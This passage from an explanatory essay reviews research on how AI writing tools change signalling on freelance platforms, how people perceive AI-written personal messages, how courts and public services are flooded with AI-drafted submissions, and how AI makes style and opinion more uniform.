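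Employers start private conversations, known as callbacks, with applicants who interest them. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared. For callbacks, the correlation fell by 70% among letters drafted with the tool and by 36% among the rest. The 36% drop fits Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's point that the mere availability of AI can weaken evidence. Some of those other letters probably came from ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe, but neither could the employers.

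The 52% figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, without an untouched market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessor, a month before the launch, so the tool may not account for the whole change. Busy employers may also have read less carefully, since the number of applications per job more than doubled in Galdin and Silbert's data. But Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications during their shorter period, and the correlation still fell. It fell by about half among employers who had recently hired on the platform and by 28% among the others, perhaps because employers who knew the old letters noticed sooner that the new ones meant less.

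Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. The correlation between job offers and reputation did not clearly change, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to.

Neither wages nor the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project changed noticeably. This is compatible with the 5% fall in wages that Galdin and Silbert simulated, because they removed the signal entirely, while real employers still learned something from letters and could examine reputation more closely. Cui and colleagues also followed the market for only five months after the launch. Different people may have got the jobs even though the totals were stable, and Galdin and Silbert expect most of the change to be in who gets hired.

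Effort still seemed to matter. Workers sent more than 75% of the AI drafts within a minute, but when a worker spent about three extra minutes on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. The editing may not have caused the difference, because people may take more care over jobs that suit them.

### Apologies, thank-you notes and suspicion

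Friends and colleagues also look for signs of effort in each other's messages. Apologies depend heavily on these signs because the reader has little trust in the sender. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, in *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), argue that a sincere apology needs both an understanding of what went wrong and visible effort. A chatbot can help the sender understand what went wrong, but it makes effort harder to show.

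Experiments support this when readers know that AI was used. Glikson and Asscher, in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies based on an imaginary conflict at work. Participants found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had relied heavily on AI. The effect was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct the grammar, according to a summary by Zhu and Molnar (2025) in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. People seem to object more to a sender leaving the thinking to AI than to a sender using it as a tool.

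*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI use makes the sender look bad or just makes the message weaker evidence of the sender's character. Participants imagined getting a message from John, a friend helping them organise a neighbourhood event. Some saw a label stating that he had written parts of it with AI. In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write such a message. The researchers turned these ratings into a score from 0 to 1, where higher scores point to a warm person and 0.5 means that the message does not help to tell the two apart. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. A message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, although that change could have been due to chance.

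The second study, with 280 people, measured how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The label lowered the rating from 5.8 to 4.8 for an apology and from 5.6 to 4.8 for thanks. For blaming and bragging, the ratings were slightly higher with the label, but not by enough to rule out chance. A general dislike of AI use would have lowered the ratings for all four messages. Asked why John had used AI, participants mostly guessed that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 coded explanations concerned bad character. So the label mainly weakened the messages as evidence of John's warmth, much as easily written letters are weak evidence in Spence's model. But it made John seem less competent whatever the message.

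In ordinary life, messages rarely come with labels saying whether AI wrote them, so readers can only suspect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on reviews of suspected AI books, describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI writing. It also cites 13 experiments in which admitting AI use lowered trust even among participants who already suspected it. Honest senders therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use, which gives readers more reason to be suspicious.

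Zhu and Molnar tested whether people are suspicious. In November 2024, they showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, which was either a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. They told one group that Alex had written the whole email, a second that a chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a score with an average of about zero.

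Alex scored 0.39 when participants knew that Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they knew that a chatbot had. Participants who were told nothing gave a score of 0.43, nearly the same as when they knew Alex had written it. Those who were told that it could be either gave 0.13, as expected if they put the chance that a chatbot wrote it at about 19%. Yet 46% of all participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

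Zhu and Molnar conclude that impressions are overly positive. This is convincing for the group that received no information, since those participants behaved as if chatbots did not exist, but it is less clear for the 19% estimate. The 46% is a share of people rather than messages, and participants had used AI for messages on only about two days in fourteen on average. Many of those uses will have been edits rather than whole emails, so 19% may be close to correct.

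The researchers offer three possible explanations for the lack of suspicion. People may not realise what chatbots can do, although participants who knew more about AI were no more suspicious. They may think it worse to accuse an honest sender than to believe a dishonest one. Or they may prefer not to know, which would fit participants' belief that their friends and relatives use chatbots for messages less than the general population does.

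These results seem to conflict with those from Freelancer.com, where employers discounted even letters written without the platform's tool. The most likely reason is that an employer on the platform compares dozens of letters for one job and loses money on a bad choice, while the participants read a single email and had nothing at stake. Yet the cover letter made participants less suspicious than any of the other emails did, which suggests that people learn to discount letters by handling many of them. Attention may explain the difference between the "Replicant Effect" and Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers, since readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment also became suspicious once the possibility of AI was raised.

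The kind of message also matters. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. A friend's thank-you note has little purpose apart from showing gratitude, whereas a work email also has to convey information.

For now, then, many people who send AI-written messages probably get full credit for them, and the recipients do not notice a loss. If readers became as wary as experienced employers, the harm would shift to people who still write for themselves, because their effort would count for less. All of these experiments on personal messages used imaginary situations, and none followed real friendships or working relationships over time. They show how readers react to AI when they think about it, but they are not yet evidence that people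 trust each other less.

Help from AI with writing also has benefits. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people replied to others who were seeking emotional support. Those who received suggestions from an AI became better at expressing empathy, especially if they had struggled with it at first. Such help may let someone who cares about a friend but cannot find the words comfort them better.

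### Whether the old signal was worth keeping

A signal that takes effort is wasteful by design. In the worked example, able workers give up half the value of the job to stand out, and AI lets them keep nearly all of that half. Before ChatGPT, the average Freelancer.com job in the sample drew 29 proposals that took about a minute and a half each, so applicants together spent around 40 minutes competing for a task that often took a few hours. Galdin and Silbert count the time saved on proposals as a gain and still find that the total falls, but only by 1%. By that estimate, the signal was worth only slightly more than the effort it took. The effect on who gets the work is a stronger reason to worry.

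The old signal could also be unfair. Some able programmers write poor English. In the worked example, a tailored letter might cost them 6 instead of 2, so they would send none, and employers would wrongly conclude that they lacked ability. With a chatbot, they can compete on the same terms as everyone else. Writers of generic letters gained most from the AI Bid Writer, which suggests that it may have helped such programmers, although Cui and colleagues could not tell an able programmer who wrote badly from a weak one.

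But employers on Freelancer.com seem to have cared more about tailoring than polish. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, an improvement of one standard deviation on the tailoring criteria was worth about $27 to an applicant, compared with $7 for the general criteria, which included clear English. A worker with imperfect grammar could still stand out by reading the job post closely. Letters probably favour fluent writers more elsewhere, such as in university admissions, where readers often judge the writing itself.

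A work history has advantages as a replacement because it is harder to fake than a letter and reflects finished jobs, but people need work to build one. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the platform when they applied. Other things being equal, employers valued a newcomer about $87 less than someone with a high reputation, a large gap when no budget exceeded $250. A good proposal was one of the few ways to narrow that gap, and it is now less effective.

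Relying on reputation can also perpetuate employers' past preferences. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued an applicant from South Asia about $75 less than an otherwise similar one from a European country where English is not the main language. Workers who were passed over for that reason will have fewer reviews, which puts them at a further disadvantage if employers give reviews more weight. In the simulation, however, hiring shifted much less between groups, such as workers from different countries, than between more and less able workers within each group. An increase in discrimination is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence so far that it would be large.

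The change therefore mainly harms able people without a track record, while helping established workers and people whose weak letters used to reveal their lower ability. Data from Freelancer.com may understate the problem, because the site displays unusually detailed reviews. School leavers looking for a first job and university applicants have much less other evidence of their ability.

A short paid trial or a supervised work sample would be a fairer signal than either letters or histories, because an able programmer could pass it with little effort in any language. Galdin and Silbert suggest something similar, contracts that let employers learn about workers by trying them out on the job. Trials take more of an employer's time than reading a letter, though, and quicker substitutes can bring back the old bias. A phone interview, for example, favours fluent speakers much as a letter favoured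 fluent writers.

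## Institutions that receive more text than they can process

When text is easier to write, people also write more of it. An employer on Freelancer.com can stop reading proposals after the first twenty, but a court or a benefits office usually has to deal with everything it receives.

In February 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times as many stories as usual, blamed language models, and temporarily closed to submissions. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, contrast the magazine with US federal courts, which cannot simply decline to hear cases. Only Congress can add permanent judges, and it has added few for decades.

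Many services have never had to serve everyone entitled to use them, because the time, money or effort it takes to submit something kept people away. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes this friction as a form of rationing and gives planning objections, letters to elected representatives and requests for official information as examples. Governments also plan around friction. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many entitled people have claimed in the past, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), a study of public services in 12 countries.

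Part of this friction is finding out what one is entitled to, part is filling in forms and collecting documents, and part is the stress of dealing with officials. Chatbots already help with the first two, and agents that chase up late replies could help with the third. Even simple technology can raise demand by reducing this friction. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

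Language models have reduced the work of writing more than the work of reading. A chatbot can draft a ten-page benefit claim in a minute, but an official still has to check the dates against the records, take responsibility for the decision and often, by law, give reasons for it.

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission affected by this problem, including patent applications, insurance claims, grant proposals and messages on dating apps. He ranks the evidence for each and flags doubtful claims, such as a blog post's figures on sales emails, none of which he traced to an original source. The list also includes fake grassroots campaigns and spam, which are misuse. Because Narayanan set out to collect evidence of the problem, the list is a better guide to where it might occur than to how often it does.

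### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

Delays do not grow in proportion to demand. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one clerk deals with them in order, taking longer over some than others. Suppose the clerk can process μ cases a day on average, and λ cases arrive. A new case finds L cases in the office on average, and each of them, like the new case itself, takes 1/μ of a day. The mean time from arrival to completion, W, is therefore (L + 1)/μ. The average number of cases in the office is also the arrival rate multiplied by how long each one stays, so L = λW. Combining the two gives

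W = 1/(μ − λ).

If the clerk can process 100 cases a day and 90 arrive, a case takes 0.1 days on average, including the wait. At 95 arrivals it takes 0.2 days, and at 99 it takes a full day. The 10% rise from 90 to 99 makes cases take ten times as long because the clerk's spare capacity falls from ten cases a day to one.

Above 100 arrivals, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows without limit, as it did in the imaginary complaints office.

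Longer submissions have much the same effect as more of them. If arrivals stay at 90 a day but each case takes 10% longer to read, the clerk's capacity drops to about 91 cases a day, and the mean time rises from 0.1 days to 1.1 days. If both changes happen together, arrivals exceed capacity.

Real offices have many clerks, and some people give up when a queue gets long, so the formula is not a forecast. But it explains why the same rise in demand could go unnoticed at one agency and cause months of delay at another. A little extra capacity can also shorten delays considerably. With 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 a day would cut the mean time from a day to 0.09 days.

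### Eighty-four public services

Schmitz and colleagues looked for real examples of what they call agentic flooding, in which AI agents strain a government service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests it receives. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web.

A language model listed services that might be affected in 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and justice, in each of the 12 countries, which produced 2,288 candidates. Further rounds of automated web searches gathered evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make submitting easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved.

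Only 84 cases in 11 countries met all three conditions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and outside sources such as news outlets blamed it in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators with 10 and benefits with 9.

In 87% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues examined, the cause was easy-to-produce, legally sophisticated text, which people usually submitted by hand. They found no clear examples yet of AI agents using government websites on their own. The number of requests rose in 60% of cases, their complexity rose in 90%, and both rose in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 to AI. Some of the letters involved ran to more than 4,000 pages.

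Most people in the dataset acted in good faith, but some did not. In Brazil, some applicants used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefits, and in the United States, organised campaigns filed mass challenges to voters' registrations. These are cases of misuse, though they may add to the same queues as honest claims.

The 84 cases do not show how common flooding is, or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 include figures on volume, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT came out. The search included only cases where someone had publicly blamed AI, so it probably missed many cases and may have wrongly included others. It also favoured services that accept long letters, where officials can recognise a chatbot's style. If an AI agent entered a claim into a form with short fields, the claim would look like any other.

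Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but the officials may not be fully independent. They read similar news about AI, and an agency with a long backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management. The dataset is good evidence that officials in many places see the problem, but weaker evidence of its size.

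### American courts

US federal courts provide much better numbers, because they record which parties have no lawyer ("pro se" parties). Excluding cases filed by prisoners, about 11% of civil cases from 2005 to 2022 involved a pro se party. Shah and Levy found that this share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged about 23,200 a year before ChatGPT and reached 41,490 in 2025. There were another 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

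The pattern is consistent with AI contributing to the growth. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of the facts, and hardly appeared in patent or securities cases. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT, so a change in one court's rules cannot explain the growth.

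These cases also create more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items in a court's record of a case, such as motions, replies and orders. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, because there were more cases and each had about 23 entries instead of 17.

Yet cases have not slowed down. The share that ended within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic, for people with and without lawyers. Judges and clerks seem to have absorbed the extra work so far, though perhaps by spending less time on each document. The federal figures are therefore better evidence that AI has increased the burden on courts than that it has delayed cases.

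Defendants also have to read what plaintiffs file and pay for a reply. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, in which employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025.

Some of the burden comes from faulty output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, such as invented precedents, 1,264 of them from 2026. Better models would reduce this part of the burden, but not necessarily the volume of filings. In September 2026, three appeals judges in Florida criticised a lawyer's rambling motion and warned that courts could "drown in a flood of filings". The lawyer denied using AI to write court filings at all, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, and judges,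 too, can only guess where a text came from.

### Why it is hard to show that AI is the cause

A good test would compare people who had access to chatbots with similar people who did not. Shah and Levy could not do this because everyone with an internet connection got access at the same time. They could only compare the years after ChatGPT's release with the long, stable period before it. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the change.

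Economic hardship may well also account for some of the recent increase in federal filings by people without lawyers. Tashea, a researcher quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, points to rising consumer debt and defaults, and notes that such filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the 2025 count was almost 80% above the earlier average, so an effect the size of the recession's would explain only a small part of the increase.

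One could also look for AI text in the documents themselves. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through an AI detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag text by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. False flags seem rare here, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT. Missed AI text would mean that the real share is higher.

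State courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases, have been harder to study. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, Stanford HAI's summary of a Stanford study of complaints in four state courts, explains that AI-generated text is hard to detect in legal writing because legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

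The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings that judges had criticised for citing fictitious cases, since AI had almost certainly helped to write those. They estimated how many new complaints were more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share was similar in San Francisco and that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

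Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show how many lawsuits chatbots cause. Someone who used a chatbot to write a complaint might have sued anyway. Someone else might sue because a chatbot told them they had a case, but fill in the court's form by hand, leaving no AI-written text to detect.

Detectable AI drafting seems to explain only part of the increase in federal suits by people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of 2.8 million federal filings, found that these suits rose from about 4,150 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,420 afterwards, so the additional suits make up about 35% of the later total. But in the two large categories that Cohen-Sasson checked for signs of AI drafting, only about 14% of freely written complaints showed them. The gap could be due to undetected AI text, people who used chatbots only for advice, or causes unrelated to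 AI.

Total filings are an even less reliable guide. State courts received 12.5 million new civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million the year before, and Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* raises generative AI as a possible reason. But the share of federal cases without lawyers was still flat in the 2023 fiscal year, so AI could explain the rise only if it affected state courts much sooner than federal ones. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know whether AI is responsible.

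### British complaints and information requests

In Britain, the evidence consists mainly of rising caseloads and the impressions of the people who deal with them. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to obtain three years of monthly figures from a dozen bodies that investigate complaints, including the Financial Ombudsman Service. The numbers fluctuate but rise overall. None of the bodies seems to have formally analysed how much of the rise is due to AI, and three years of figures are too few to show the trend before ChatGPT. Caseloads can also rise because services get worse, as the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's review showed.

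Freedom of information requests are especially easy to produce with a chatbot because a person can ask for almost any record without giving a reason. According to The MJ, a local government magazine, many public authorities received more of these requests in 2025, and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has suggested that AI may be the reason. The same article quotes a complaint that AI is making requests "more complex than they need to be".

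In *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), the ICO set out to keep information accessible and the service workable, without trying to ban chatbots. Its guidance, *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, offers a notice for authorities' websites that asks people who draft with AI to check that the final wording reflects what they want to know. The notice costs almost nothing and excludes nobody, but it relies on goodwill and addresses overly complicated requests more than large numbers of clear ones.

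### Scientific papers

Researchers face this problem both as authors and as reviewers. arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that it would limit each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person does little when the growth comes from many people who each post one or two papers, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit.

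STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now limits authors to five papers, lists submissions publicly under their authors' names, and requires a video in which one author explains the work. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. By November 2026, the public list still had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at the previous two editions, though there might have been more without the rules. The video may be more useful as evidence of understanding than as a barrier, much like an interview that replaces a cover letter.

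Even if editors could read everything, cheap polish could make acceptance by a journal less meaningful. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, analyse this with a mathematical model. They divide an author's effort into substance, meaning the work that determines what a paper establishes, and presentation. The chance that a journal accepts the paper is

e(π₀ + sₓx + s_y y),

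where x is the effort spent on substance and y the effort spent on presentation. The two weights sₓ and s_y describe how strongly reviewers respond to each, π₀ is a starting value, and e represents how much expert assessment the journal provides.

Bichler and Gopal compare the journal with a website that only runs automated checks for errors. They prove that the journal leads to more substantive work only if the weight reviewers give presentation relative to substance is below a certain threshold. The threshold falls when presentation becomes easier, as long as the two kinds of effort compete for an author's resources as strongly as before, because authors then respond to the same reward for polish by putting more effort into polish and less into substance. A journal whose reviewers have always slightly favored good prose could therefore start to do harm even if they review as before.

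In Bichler and Gopal's model, a journal can also lose its reputation. The value of an acceptance to an author depends on the share of accepted papers that are genuine contributions. Suppose a journal accepts 90 genuine papers and 10 worthless ones, a share of 90%. If a flood of submissions raises the number of accepted worthless papers to 60, the share falls to 60%, and every acceptance is worth a third less. Some good authors may then stop submitting, which lowers the share again. Bichler and Gopal show that once a journal accepts more than a certain amount of junk, participation by good authors can collapse rather than decline gradually.

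Automated checks can catch fabricated results, but they will pass a correct paper that nobody needs. In an experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite, 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. The studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. In a journal that the agents founded, referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected ones.

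Submissions to the management journal Organization Science rose by about 42% after ChatGPT's release. It is not known whether any journal is close to the collapse described in the model, since that depends on how often reviewers accept junk and how much they reward polish. The model also assumes that AI makes it easier to do research and write papers but not to judge which questions to ask, which may not remain true. The paper's most practical suggestion is that journals should have reviewers assess a submission's contribution separately from its presentation.

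### How institutions can respond

An overloaded institution can reduce the number of submissions or increase the number it can process. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures such as advice on using chatbots. Governments made submitting harder in 14 cases, redesigned part of the service in 13, and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

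| Response | More submissions | Longer submissions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Helps if the fee is large compared with the possible gain | Little effect | Excludes people who cannot pay |
| Limits per person | Helps if a few people submit a lot | Little effect | Blocks some people with several good claims |
| Identity checks | Helps to enforce limits and stop fake submissions | Little effect | Excludes people without documents or digital skills |
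| Redesign | Helps if fewer people need to apply | Helps if forms replace free text | Often takes years and new laws |
| AI for reading and sorting | Helps officials keep up | Helps officials keep up | Errors, bias and legal limits |

Institutions can introduce fees, limits and identity checks quickly because these need little new equipment. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for information requests after a wave of AI-generated requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. But complexity rose in 90% of the cases in the dataset, and these measures don't shorten long submissions such as a 4,000-page letter.

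Fees also have to be high to deter someone with a lot to gain. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and the number of people suing without lawyers nearly doubled anyway. Courts can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it, which protects access to justice but makes the fee less of a barrier.

Institutions could make many submissions unnecessary by redesigning their processes. If an agency already has the records that show who is entitled to a benefit, it can pay people without waiting for them to apply. A council that gets the same information request from 200 people could publish the answer. mySociety recommends this kind of approach, which shares a benefit that would otherwise go only to the people who write in. The redesigns in the dataset were much more modest. South Korea, for example, introduced a service for checking whether a case number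 in a legal document is genuine.

Using AI to process incoming text addresses the cause most directly, because the problem arises when text becomes easier to write than to read. Officials have used AI to summarise opinion in large numbers of consultation responses and to detect fake medical certificates. About a dozen of 51 Californian courts said they use commercial AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Such tools also raise the question of how much judgement officials should hand over to a model.

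AI can also help people before their papers reach a judge. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes planned trials with the Los Angeles Superior Court, in which researchers will test clearer notices, referrals to legal help and AI checks for errors for tenants without lawyers. A tenant who corrects a mistake in advance saves the court time and has a better chance of being heard.

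### Who pays when friction returns

The quickest responses also burden poorer users the most. Suppose two people are each owed a $400 refund and have an even chance of winning it, so each claim is worth $200 on average. A $50 fee leaves the claim worthwhile for both, but if one of them has only $30 in the bank, that person cannot pay it, even though their claim is as strong as the other's.

Other barriers have similar effects. In-person appointments are harder for people who would lose a day's wages or who live far from the office, and online identity checks are harder for people without a recent phone or the right papers. Wealthier people can pay for a lawyer, or a more capable agent, to handle the procedure. Chatbots had made it easier for people with little education or confidence to write to the authorities, and these barriers could exclude many of them again.

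Some friction could be fairer, such as a limit of 20 information requests a month, which would barely affect an ordinary citizen but would stop someone from sending thousands. Limits need an identity check, or people can evade them with false names. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments add digital identity to the most exposed services before a surge arrives, while there is still time to help people who would struggle to use it.

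### How much people have gained

Cohen-Sasson found that federal judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of the others. The complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more legal citations and so looked more professional, but the people who filed them were no more likely to win. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use chatbots, perhaps because no lawyer would represent them, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that chatbots ruined good cases.

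People can also gain from chatbots without winning more often. If a chatbot helps someone bring a valid claim they would otherwise have dropped, that person is better off even if the average success rate falls. Complaints with signs of AI were more likely to come from people who appeared in the data for the first time, so the increase is not only due to a few habitual litigants. But Cohen-Sasson also found that the surge did not clearly come from the poorer groups that access-to-justice campaigners usually have in mind. A gain for people who could not afford a lawyer is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

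The harm to institutions has so far been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for more money, but less strain than organised mass-comment campaigns had caused. The more serious cases included German social courts, objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. In each, a successful submission brought money or forced officials to act, and the difficulty of applying had been almost the only limit on numbers. Schmitz and colleagues expect tax offices to face a similar risk, but think governments can prevent a collapse by making it harder to submit, as they have done in earlier surges.

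That is reassuring mainly for the agencies. Officials in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches, which kept the workload down but may have left some sincere comments unread. Backlogs also don't include people who give up because of a new fee.

Faster processing would not solve every problem. If AI helped everyone entitled to a benefit to claim it, a budget based on past claims would run out even if officials answered every claim on time. Schmitz and colleagues think governments that cannot find the extra money are likely to cut the benefit. People who had always claimed it would then receive less.

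## Language, style and opinion becoming more alike

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of style, content or opinion across a population of texts or people. It is a separate problem from volume. Letters that have nothing in common can still overwhelm an office, and something may be lost if texts become more alike, even where their number causes no trouble. Detecting homogenisation requires comparing texts with one another.

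Style, ideas and opinions can each become more uniform without the others. Two hundred objections to a new road might share the same phrases but raise different problems, or they might all raise traffic noise in different words. The neighbours might also come to agree about the road for different reasons. Planners lose little when objections share phrases, but they could miss a serious flaw in the plan if everyone raises the same problem.

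### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, which gives 0.8.

To compare texts with each other, researchers use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

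cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings can contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose three people's essays have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The three pairs score 0.6, 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.47. If the same people wrote with a chatbot and their essays had the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the pairs would score 0.8, 0.96 and 0.6, an average of 0.79.

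The usual measure of how much opinions differ is the standard deviation. If five neighbours rate their support for the road at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, the standard deviation is about 28. If they all move halfway towards 50, it drops to about 14 and the average stays the same. If they all become ten points more favourable instead, the average rises to 60 but the standard deviation is still about 28, so persuading people doesn't necessarily make them more alike.

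Similarity scores also need a suitable baseline. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests that they form an "Artificial Hivemind". They treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using a baseline of about 0.11 from answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher than 0.11. Even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

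Some metaphors are very common in models' answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

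### Why writers get similar help

In pre-training, a model learns which continuations of a text are common. Suppose 40% of people would compare time to a river, and every other comparison is rarer. A model that imitated people exactly would choose the river 40% of the time, but one trained to give the best answer might choose it almost every time, making a common preference nearly universal in its output.

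Post-training can make models' answers less varied because the people who rate them tend to prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises research that calls this preference "typicality bias" and attributes part of the narrowing to it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which models still gave varied answers after learning to follow instructions, but gave less varied ones after training on people's preferences.

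Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four openly available models after each stage of post-training and found that answers were already very similar before any training on preferences. They then trained a model on about a thousand examples of following instructions, to which they added metaphors of their own. Adding a single metaphor that used the model's most common comparison for a topic raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92% of answers. Adding a single unlikely metaphor, such as hope as ice cream eaten after a breakup, had no such effect. For time, the model picked up an unlikely comparison only after five to seven copies of the metaphor were added. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the common comparisons come from pre-training and that later training mostly reveals and strengthens them. If so, hiring raters with more adventurous taste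 would make answers only a little more varied.

Chatbots can make writing more alike across a whole population because a few companies supply most of them, and their products tend to change texts in similar ways. This would not necessarily happen if writers used models that changed texts in different ways.

How much AI makes writing more alike also depends partly on whether writers accept the model's suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI assistant switch from searching their memory for ideas to judging and developing the ones on the screen. A writer who rejects a suggestion may still end up writing about its subject.

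### Stories and essays

The best-known experiment on this effect is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to get no help, the option of one short story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

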